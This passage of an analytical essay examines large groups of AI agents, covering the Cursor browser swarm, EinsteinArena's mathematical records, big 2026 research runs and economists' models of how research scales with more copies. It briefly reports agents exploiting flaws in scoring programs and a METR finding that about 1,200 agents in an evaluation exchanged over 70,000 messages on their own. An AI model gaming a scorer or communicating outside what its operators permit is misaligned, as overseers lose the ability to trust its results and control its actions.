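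The developer's figures are also imprecise. Lin thought the agents made thousands of commits an hour at the peak, but even at 1,000 an hour they would have made all of the project's nearly 30,000 commits in 30 hours rather than a week. They may have reached the higher rate only briefly. Counts of the browser's size range from over one million lines in Cursor's announcement to over three million in the outside analysis, so line count is a poor measure of what the agents achieved.

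The nearest thing to a comparison with one agent is a browser that embedding-shapes built in three days by directing a single Codex agent from OpenAI. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that the browser had 20,000 lines of code and displayed ordinary web pages when Willison tried it. It used no code libraries beyond what the operating system provided, whereas Cursor's agents had used existing libraries for parts of their browser. Willison had expected such a project to require a sophisticated group of agents and millions of lines of code, but concluded that one agent and a talented engineer were enough for a good basic version.

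This was not a fair test of Cursor's approach, because a person guided the single agent throughout, whereas nobody could steer Cursor's agents once they had started, and the smaller browser covered much less of what a browser has to do. Still, it shows that one agent may be able to produce the impressive part of a swarm's output, so the use of a large group is not evidence that the task needed one.

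### Agents that build on strangers' solutions

*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* describes EinsteinArena, a public platform where sharing clearly shaped the results. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) launched it in March 2026. It lists unsolved mathematical problems, and agents can submit solutions, download the best solutions so far and discuss them. The agents belong to different people and run on various models, so they are not all copies of one AI.

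For each problem, a public program scores any solution, and agents can run it before they submit. A good solution may take days to find but only moments to check, so it is well worth sharing. By May 2026, agents had beaten the previous best result on 11 of the 15 problems.

One of these problems is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The answer is 12 in three dimensions but unknown in eleven, where the best known arrangement before EinsteinArena had 593 spheres. The platform set the task of placing 594 and scored each attempt by the total overlap between the spheres, so a score of zero meant a valid arrangement.

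The agents reached it in several steps:

1. An agent called CHRONOS made small improvements to early attempts that were far from valid.
2. An agent called Gradient found a different arrangement with an overlap of 0.156. Several agents then refined it but could not get close to zero.
3. Alpha Omega Agents submitted another new arrangement, which reduced the overlap to 0.0119. Others kept its overall structure and reduced the overlap much further.
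4. KawaiiCorgi replaced the official score with a smoother one that a standard method could minimise more easily. It then noticed that most of the numbers describing the angles between spheres were almost whole numbers. Rounding them produced an exactly valid arrangement.

KawaiiCorgi could start from a nearly valid arrangement instead of repeating the earlier work. The history also resembles Lazer and Friedman's simulations, in which agents could get stuck improving one solution. Here, several agents refined Gradient's arrangement for a long time, and a different agent ended the plateau with a new arrangement. Copies of one model with the same instructions might have been less likely to produce the new arrangement.

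Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend the result to 604 spheres. One agent compared the valid arrangements of 594 to 600 spheres, found that they shared a core of 496, and used this to search a larger family of structures. The open community added one sphere to the record, and the researchers' follow-up added the other ten.

On another problem, about how strongly a function can overlap with a shifted copy of itself, the agents made progress mainly by representing the function in finer detail. Earlier systems had used 50,000 steps. One agent doubled that number, four others improved the solution, and one of those four then increased the number of steps to 400,000 and refined the solution again. Together they raised the best known bound from 0.9610 to 0.9626.

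Some of the other records improved only in the sixth or seventh decimal place. Bianchi and colleagues inferred which agents had built on others' work partly from how similar the solutions were, but similarity can't fully distinguish borrowing from two agents independently having the same idea. There was also no comparison group of equally many agents working in isolation, so the records do not show how much the sharing added. SimpleTES, a separate search system, has since beaten the platform's result on one problem.

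The scoring programs needed regular repairs. Because agents pursued the best score, they exposed numerical errors that an ordinary user might never notice. The program for the sphere problem could not at first distinguish a tiny overlap from none, so the organisers changed it to calculate with 80 digits. Otherwise, every agent could have built on an arrangement that only seemed valid.

### Research that outruns its reviewers

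Few research questions come with a program that scores the answer. The table compares four large runs from 2026. Its figures come from *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), except those for Research City, Asaria and colleagues' system of research agents with periodic conferences.

| Run | Agents | Main result | Checks by late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Riemann zeta function | About 60 | A much stronger bound on where the function's zeros lie | Formal proof; a separate proof by another method |
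| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes equations | About 10,000 | A claimed proof that fluid equations can break down | Formal proof; independent review unfinished |
| Purdue University, optimisation and physical science | Thousands over several weeks | 45 potential papers and 8 proposed laboratory programmes | Reviews by agents, some formal proofs, a partial human check |
| Research City, training of language models | About 10,000 in total | A claimed saving of about 30% in computing power | Other groups of agents disagree; no outside review |

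Gusev and Bernal Neira ran the Purdue agents themselves. They gave the agents a topic or a whole field, along with access to papers and software, and told them to make progress and not stop. They supplied no scientific ideas. The agents kept their notes and a collection of papers on one machine. The agents used models from Anthropic and OpenAI through subscriptions costing $800 a month. At normal prices, the first four weeks of usage would have cost more than $15,000.

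The two researchers could not keep up with checking the results. At three working days for each of the 53 potential papers and laboratory programmes, one person would need 159 working days, or more than seven months. The researchers consider three days too short to check a full paper carefully. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but this is weak evidence about the rest.

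Other groups have the same problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention that the builders of the ScientistTwo system generated 86 papers but had human reviewers read only 33. If nobody can tell which findings are right, a larger collective mainly adds to the number waiting to be checked.

Agents can do some of the checking. In the Purdue runs, a new agent had to review every result. The researchers withheld the group's shared context from these reviewers because a reviewer that had read the earlier reasoning might have accepted the same mistake. They also had one company's model check the work of the other company's model.

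The agents wrote a shared program to check mathematical bounds and reported that it had confirmed bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. A later review by agents found that the program accepted some invalid steps, which put every result that relied on it in doubt. After they repaired it, only 188 of the 269 results passed. About 30% of the original confirmations had therefore been unjustified, though the rejected results were not necessarily false. New calculations then raised the number of confirmed results to 203.

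Correlated errors also limit what extra reviewers can add. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which nine AI judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. By the formula for correlated votes, this implies a correlation of about 0.44 between judges, so even an unlimited number of them would be equivalent to only about 2.3 independent votes.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest of these runs worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as air and water. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether solutions to these equations always stay smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that, when a smooth outside force drives the fluid, some quantity in the solution can become infinite in a finite time. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, about ten thousand agents running an internal model produced the proof in 88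 hours.

They then spent another 17 hours writing the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A Lean proof guarantees that the formal statement follows from the accepted axioms, but mathematicians still have to check that the statement matches the announced result. When Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote in late September, independent mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page report. In the first two outside papers about the construction, researchers assumed that it was correct and studied what it depended on.

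The claim covers the versions of the prize problem that include an outside force, but most people mean the versions without one when they refer to the problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled", but it was still deciding what the result had achieved and who deserved credit. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

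The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million each on average. An agent with a million-token context could have held less than 0.001% of the group's output at once. The agents must therefore have shared whatever they learned from each other very selectively or in condensed form. The totals do not show how they divided the work, or whether a few lines of reasoning led to the proof while most of the others contributed nothing.

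In the run on the Riemann zeta function, a member of Anthropic's staff with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of the function all lie on one line. The model did not prove it, but it raised the share of these zeros known to lie on the line from about 42% to more than 66%. It generated over 600 initial ideas, coordinated about sixty other agents and wrote about 31 million tokens, roughly a four-thousandth of what OpenAI's agents wrote. The two problems are too different for this comparison to show how much the extra agents helped, but about sixty agents were evidently enough for a major result.

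A much smaller team had come close to OpenAI's result. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge worked for about a year with agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. In August 2026 they proved a similar breakdown for two related systems of fluid equations, and they published the proof the day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says that OpenAI's run began after the company heard about their progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from what he had typed into its Codex agent. If OpenAI's agents started from a promising human idea, the run shows how fast a large group can complete an approach but is weaker evidence that the group can find one.

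### Ten thousand researchers with the same interests

Research City's total of about ten thousand agents includes every agent that has ever done research in it. A few hundred lead investigators, grouped into labs, write proposals and compete for computing power. Three AI judges score each proposal separately, and each successful investigator directs a group of around a hundred agents. When Asaria and colleagues reported on it, the labs had submitted about 150 proposals and received a few tens of grants.

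The first request asked only for better ways to train language models and did not name a technique. The labs read the published research, and their work converged on the idea of building a large model from a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch, although the labs had different assignments and attitudes to risk. Asaria and colleagues also cite a study in which only about 200 of 4,000 research ideas from language models (about 5%) were not duplicates.

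Sharing papers did lead to a better test of the idea. One lab had found a small gain but left it unclear whether to count the computing power used to train the smaller model. Another lab read this, rebuilt the whole experiment and counted that computing power against the new method. It reported a gain more than twice as large, equivalent to reaching the same quality with about 30% less computing power. Several labs that had not exchanged messages then ran their own tests and did not all reach the same answer.

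The later labs worked separately and disagreed, which showed that the result depended on how they ran the test. If they had discussed the question first, they might have agreed and not found this out. A human then requested a new experiment to settle the dispute, so the labs still depended on a person to choose what to resolve next.

### Exchange without a common task

Agents also communicate without a joint project. Moltbook is a forum whose members are all AI agents, and Bianchi and colleagues describe group behaviour there that resembles that of human online communities. But agents can imitate the habits of a forum without learning anything. To show that they learned, a study would have to find that agents that read each other's posts then did something better than similar agents that had not.

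METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Asaria and colleagues argue that any large population of agents will organise itself in some way, whether or not its designers plan for it. If that is right, an operator who runs thousands of copies should decide in advance what they may share, because the copies will not stay separate by default.

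## Estimates of what the collective could do

Nobody has taken a million capable copies that share what they learn and compared them with smaller groups of the same copies. Estimates of what such a collective could do are therefore based on analogies with human organisations and on economists' models of research.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three ways a system could far surpass people. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing person or organisation in many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer. Bostrom expects a collective to do best on problems that split into parts its members can solve in parallel and check separately.

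Copying one AI adds only to the collective form, because the millionth copy is no cleverer or faster than the first. Forecasters often assume that the copies will also think much faster than people, which makes it easy to mistake the effects of speed for the effects of having many copies.

In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo (2020) argues that the group, rather than a single AI, may be the right thing to assess. Humans took over the world from chimpanzees because millions of them learned from each other; no single human was clever enough to do it alone. Even a company that trains just one artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human abilities in every area, will have strong incentives to copy it and let the copies share new knowledge. Finding that one copy is about as clever as a person would then be a poor measure of what the copies could do together.

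Ngo also gives a reason to expect less from a collective than from one larger mind. He thinks a person with a brain twice the normal size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together, because the parts of one mind develop together and so fit together efficiently. A collective has the advantage that it can reorganise itself, which is much easier than redesigning a brain. Nobody can test the claim about brains, but it is a reason not to estimate a collective's ability by adding up the abilities of its members.

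### A firm made of copies

Patel's 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like* is one of the most detailed descriptions of such a collective. He wrote it with help from the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and was 25% sure that it roughly describes how firms of AGIs will work. He thinks people pay too much attention to how clever each AI will be and overlook what AIs gain from being digital.

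The first gain comes from copying. A firm can spend a lot on training one AI engineer because it can spread the cost over thousands of copies. It can also copy a whole team that has worked well together. In Patel's example, copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace the company's 30,000 middle managers and review every piece of code and every customer message.

Above them is a central mind that Patel calls "mega-Sundar". Unlike a human chief executive, who sees only filtered reports, mega-Sundar keeps sending out specialised copies and reabsorbing what they learn. It can do so by reading written summaries, receiving the copies' internal representations directly, or making precise edits to its own weights. Patel expects almost no miscommunication.

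Filling a role would cost only the computing power, so the firm could have as many excellent engineers as it could afford to run. It could also concentrate its spending on the most valuable decisions. Patel thinks it could be worth spending $100 billion a year for Google to run the central mind. That mind would test strategies in simulations before choosing one.

Finally, firms could evolve. Patel, drawing on the writer Gwern Branwen, argues that a successful company can't reproduce itself because it consists of people. An automated firm could copy its best department, or all of itself, and profits and losses would show which versions worked.

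If the AIs are as capable as Patel assumes, copying and scaling them requires little besides chips. Merging what the copies learn is much less certain. Written summaries work today but leave things out, and nobody yet has a reliable way to combine what many working copies have learned into one network. Copies can most easily use each other's internal representations if they have the same weights, but Patel's specialised workers are distilled versions with different weights. A firm that specialises its copies more may therefore have to rely more on ordinary messages.

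Patel also cites historical evidence that larger populations produce more ideas. But each person added to a population has had different experiences, while copies of one AI differ only in what they experience after they start. The evidence may therefore support the value of varied experience more than the value of more copies.

### Fewer layers of management

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, treats collectives as one of four routes from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI). To count as ASI, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and it must do so perhaps ten times faster.

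Genewein and colleagues point out that human organisations need many layers of management because people communicate slowly, whereas an AI chief executive might in effect talk to every employee. A rough calculation partly supports this. Suppose each of a million copies writes a 500-word report, or about 670 tokens. A copy with a context of a million tokens can read about 1,500 reports at once, so about 670 copies could read all the reports and summarise them for one copy at the centre. That makes two layers of management, while a human firm of the same size in which each manager supervises ten people would need six.

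The central copy would still know very little about any one worker, because each summary it read would cover 1,500 reports. If it needed a detail that a summary left out, it would have to ask for it.

According to Genewein and colleagues, human groups gain mainly from working in parallel and from the diversity that comes with specialisation. Today's AI groups, they write, often gain only from parallel work, because their specialists are usually one general model with different instructions. They call it an open question how far copies of one model can achieve more together than separately.

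They are more confident about copies that are both numerous and fast. They find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level copies, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would not together amount to superintelligence.

### How many copies, and how fast

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of an AI programmer in March 2027. The copies do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up 30 times, but the company's algorithms improve only 4 times as fast as before. By September, 300,000 copies of a better AI think at 50 times human speed, so each does about a year of thinking every week. Progress is then about 50 times as fast as it would be with people alone.

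Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year. They multiply 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms, which gives 11.25, and round down. If that growth lasted a decade, developers could run ten billion copies of today's AI for each one they can run now. Genewein and colleagues stress that any of the three trends may slow, and that newer models may need more computing power per copy. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) also thinks there could soon be billions of agents that think much faster than people and do almost everything better.

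These figures describe how much labour there would be. Estimating what it would achieve also requires knowing how quickly the benefit of extra workers falls. Patel asked in *Questions about the Future of AI* how large the "parallelization penalty" would be when several workers each see only part of a problem.

### Turning workers into research

The standard way to answer that question comes from the economist Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). Let *A* be the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of AI software, and *N* the number of researchers. In one common form of his equation,

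growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *N*^*λ* / *A*^*β*.

Here *θ* is a constant that sets the scale, and *β* measures how much harder it becomes to find improvements as the technology advances. The parallelisation exponent, *λ*, measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually assumed to be below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others.

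| Exponent *λ* | A million copies count as | Ten times the copies multiply progress by | Copies needed for ten times the progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 workers | 10 | 10 times as many |
| 0.75 | 31,600 workers | 5.6 | 22 times as many |
| 0.5 | 1,000 workers | 3.2 | 100 times as many |
| 0.2 | 16 workers | 1.6 | 100,000 times as many |
| 0.1 | 4 workers | 1.3 | 10 billion times as many |

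"Workers" in the second column means workers whose efforts add up perfectly. A human team also loses some effort to duplication, so a fair comparison applies the exponent to both the copies and the team. With an exponent of 0.5, a million copies make progress about 32 times as fast as 1,000 people of the same ability.

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb write in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that economists have no consensus on the value of *λ*. They use 1 for their main results and 0.75 as a check. Tom Davidson uses 0.7 in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a model of how quickly AI might advance. At that value, a million copies count as about 15,800 workers.

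Some models give larger gains from adding researchers. In an illustrative model by Davidson and Daniel Eth for the research organisation Forethought, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, as the futurist Ramez Naam notes in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*. In a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Taken alone, that corresponds to an exponent of about 1.4, as if extra researchers made the existing ones more productive.

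The exponent *λ* is hard to measure because historical trends mostly show the ratio *λ*/*β*. If the number of researchers grows by a steady percentage each year, the technology in Jones's equation eventually grows by *λ*/*β* times that percentage. The same steady trend therefore fits both *λ* = 0.5 with *β* = 1 and *λ* = 1 with *β* = 2. But if a laboratory suddenly had a million times as many researchers, progress would at first be 1,000 times as fast in the first case and a million times as fast in the second. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of the research group Epoch AI, surveys ways of estimating such equations, and its results for software are mainly estimates of this ratio.

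The ratio also determines whether AI research could keep accelerating. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of AI software lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Their research input then rises by a factor of 2^*λ*, while further progress becomes 2^*β* times as hard. Each improvement speeds up the next only if *λ* is greater than *β*. Naam tentatively estimates that the feedback in software is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

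### What the evidence on agents suggests

Naam believes that far lower exponents may be realistic for AI agents, and that even a power law may overstate the returns. He argues that the best evidence from larger teams shows logarithmic returns or worse. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount, so going from 100,000 agents to a million helps no more than going from one to ten.

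He also reports that OpenAI's use of tokens per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. Used to estimate *λ*, these figures give about 0.1, which is probably too pessimistic because the experiments may have become more ambitious and a shortage of chips may have limited how many the company could run. Still, the figures show that a huge increase in AI activity can produce a small increase in one kind of research output.

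Test scores are an even less direct guide. A score can't exceed 100%, so the gains from extra agents must eventually shrink, whereas the amount of useful research has no such ceiling. Park and colleagues found that five copies sharing their findings matched 33 independent ones on ARC-AGI-3, but this doesn't measure *λ* either, because it compares two ways of organising copies rather than how performance changes as one kind of group grows.

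The exponent may also change as developers start to train large models for teamwork, as Jha and colleagues did with tiny ones. Noam Brown of OpenAI has said that the company now trains some models alongside other agents and encourages them to reach goals together, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*.

Genewein and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Swarm scaling* (September 2026) among recent work on the tradeoff between time and total tokens in larger groups of agents. A group can be well worth running because it finishes sooner, even if it uses many more tokens than a single agent. Naam makes the same distinction when he says that more agents help mainly with speed and much less with harder problems.

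### Why speed is worth more than numbers

If every member of a group thinks and works ten times as fast, the group gets through ten years of work in one year. It loses nothing to the parallelisation exponent, because there are no extra workers to coordinate. For *N* copies that run at *s* times human speed, research input is therefore

*s* × *N*^*λ*.

With an exponent of 0.5, a tenfold speed-up has the same effect as a hundredfold increase in copies. For the same total amount of thinking, fewer but faster copies therefore do more. Ten thousand copies at human speed count as 100 workers, while a thousand copies at ten times that speed count as 316.

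Adding copies is an inefficient way to speed up work that has to happen in order. Suppose a problem takes ten tests, each lasting a day, and the yes-or-no result of each test determines the next one. One copy needs ten days. To finish in a day, a group has to run every test that might be needed at the same time. That means one test for the first step, two for the second, four for the third and so on, for a total of 1,023. If each test had ten possible results instead of two, the group would need more than a billion copies. A single copy that ran each test ten times as fast would also finish in a day.

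However, running each copy faster usually means running fewer copies, because chips are most efficient when they serve many at once. With an exponent of 0.5, a tenfold speed-up is still worthwhile if the operator can keep more than 1/100 of the copies; with 0.75, the threshold rises to about 1/22. Sutton's AI, which has to choose between making copies and improving itself, could therefore also use its extra computing power to think faster.

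Genewein and colleagues' bar for superintelligence illustrates the difference. Suppose that copies had to do in one year what 20,000 human experts do in ten, with the same expertise and coordinating as well as people do. At human speed, this would take 2 million copies if the exponent is 0.5 and about 430,000 if it is 0.75. At ten times human speed, it would take 20,000 copies whatever the exponent is.

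The same formula gives a much larger multiplier for *AI 2027* than the scenario itself does. If the company would otherwise have 1,000 human researchers of equal ability, 300,000 copies at 50 times human speed provide about 870 times as much research input with an exponent of 0.5, and about 3,600 times as much with 0.75. In the scenario, progress speeds up only 50 times, because the company lacks the computing power to run enough experiments to make use of all that labour.

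### Should copies have a lower exponent than people?

Economists take all their values for the exponent from studies of human research, and a group of AI copies differs from a group of people in ways that could raise or lower the exponent.

The main argument for a lower exponent is that copies think alike. Suppose a model's weights and instructions make 1,000 research ideas seem worth trying, and each copy picks one at random. A hundred copies try about 95 different ideas, a thousand try about 632, and ten thousand try essentially all 1,000. Going from a hundred copies to a thousand corresponds to an exponent of about 0.8, the next tenfold increase to about 0.2, and further increases add nothing. If 10,000 people with varied backgrounds instead chose from 100,000 ideas, they would try about 9,500 different ones.

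This example also suggests that no single exponent fits every group size. An exponent estimated from the growth of human research communities may be about right for a thousand copies but far too high for a million. The same limit applies to votes by correlated copies, any number of which may be worth only a few independent votes.

Copies can, however, divide up the work unusually well. If each copy claims a different idea, a thousand copies try all 1,000 ideas, instead of the 632 or so they would try on average by choosing at random. They also need less time to understand each other's results, and a new copy doesn't need years of education. Patel adds that an automated firm has no employees whose goals differ from the firm's. That assumes the copies share goals, which identical weights do not guarantee, as Jha and colleagues found when they rewarded identical agents separately.

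Copies also have the advantage of equal ability, since the millionth is as able as the first. When a field hires more people, it may have to take less talented ones, which makes the benefit of adding researchers look smaller in historical data. Bloom and colleagues partly correct for this by weighting researchers by their pay. Without a correction, an estimate from human data would understate the benefit of adding copies.

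The balance probably depends on whether the copies encounter new information. Easy coordination helps as long as there are enough different ideas to assign. Once the copies have tried the ideas their shared weights lead them to, they need new results or different contexts to come up with more. Copies that all read the same papers in a data centre should therefore have a lower exponent than copies that work in a thousand different places.

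### One mind that learns every field

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks a single AI that learned every field in turn would outperform a collective of specialists. Like Sotala and Valpola's economist and physicist, specialists have to guess what to tell each other. With 100 fields there are 4,950 pairs of fields, and the team might have to hold a conversation about each pair.

The objection, which is similar to Ngo's claim about the larger brain, is a good argument against giving each copy only the knowledge for its own job. But if one mind learns the fields in sequence and each takes a month, 100 fields take more than eight years at human speed, or two months at 50 times human speed.

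Once that AI exists, its owner can copy it, so a collective can consist entirely of generalists, and the owner need not choose between one generalist and many specialists. Language models are already partway to being such generalists. Patel points out that even a small model stores more knowledge of both particle physics and leaking drains than any non-expert has, and storing facts takes so few resources that developers may as well leave most of them in specialised models.

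Byrnes's objection is stronger for new discoveries. If one copy learns something in a chemistry laboratory and another learns something in a court, neither has both facts in its context. The copies have become specialists, even though they started with the same knowledge. How much the collective loses depends on how well it can combine these findings, which is why Patel's central mind matters so much to his argument.

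### Waiting for experiments

Thinking is only part of research. Suppose people spend 80% of a project thinking and writing code, and 20% waiting for experiments to finish. If AIs do the first part 50 times as fast, the project goes about 4.6 times as fast. Even if they did the first part instantly, it would go only five times as fast.

AI copies doing AI research need the same scarce chips as their experiments, so a company that uses nearly all of its chips to run copies has almost none left to test their ideas. Genewein and colleagues also warn that AI researchers will have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results.

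The usual reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they can find mistakes before a long run starts, test ideas on small models first, or choose the most informative experiments. It is unclear how far this can go. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power. In one version of their model, labour replaced computing power easily, but in another, which accounted for the need for experiments to keep up with the size of the largest models, it could hardly replace computing power at all.

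Besiroglu makes a broader objection in his interview with Patel, *AGI is still 30 years away*. He compares talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines became much more powerful, but changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities mattered too. By analogy, a million extra minds might achieve less than expected until everything around them has also changed. He still expects explosive economic growth, so his objection concerns what causes it and how soon it comes.

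### Minds that need bodies

Many things can only be learned from the physical world, and thinking faster does not speed it up. Genewein and colleagues suggest that systems such as the weather, living organisms, economies and societies may be too complex to simulate accurately enough. Building things also takes time.

Suppose a biologist needs one day to plan an experiment and 30 days to grow the cells. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast cuts each round from 31 days to just over 30, a saving of about 3%. Extra copies help more than extra speed in this case, though the opposite is usually true, because a thousand copies that each have a laboratory can run a thousand experiments in the same month.

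This objection therefore applies mainly to a collective confined to a data centre. Copies with many bodies, or with jobs in many places, can make observations that take a long time in parallel, and what each one observes is new to the others. According to the theory of what copies can tell each other, sharing should be most valuable in this case. This also fits Patel's expectation that what a hive mind learns will depend on how many instances are out at work.

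More bodies can't remove every delay. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, ten rounds in the biologist's laboratory take about 300 days. The copies could avoid the wait only by running all the possible follow-ups in advance, and the number of experiments would then multiply with each round, as in the ten-test problem. A thousand laboratories are most useful for questions that can be studied at the same time, such as which of a thousand molecules kills a bacterium.

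Bodies and laboratories are also much harder to copy than software. A company with enough chips can start another 10,000 copies of a model in minutes, but to give them bodies it has to build 10,000 robots, find places for them to work and keep them running. For this kind of learning, the number of copies in the research equation should include only those that can observe or test something new.
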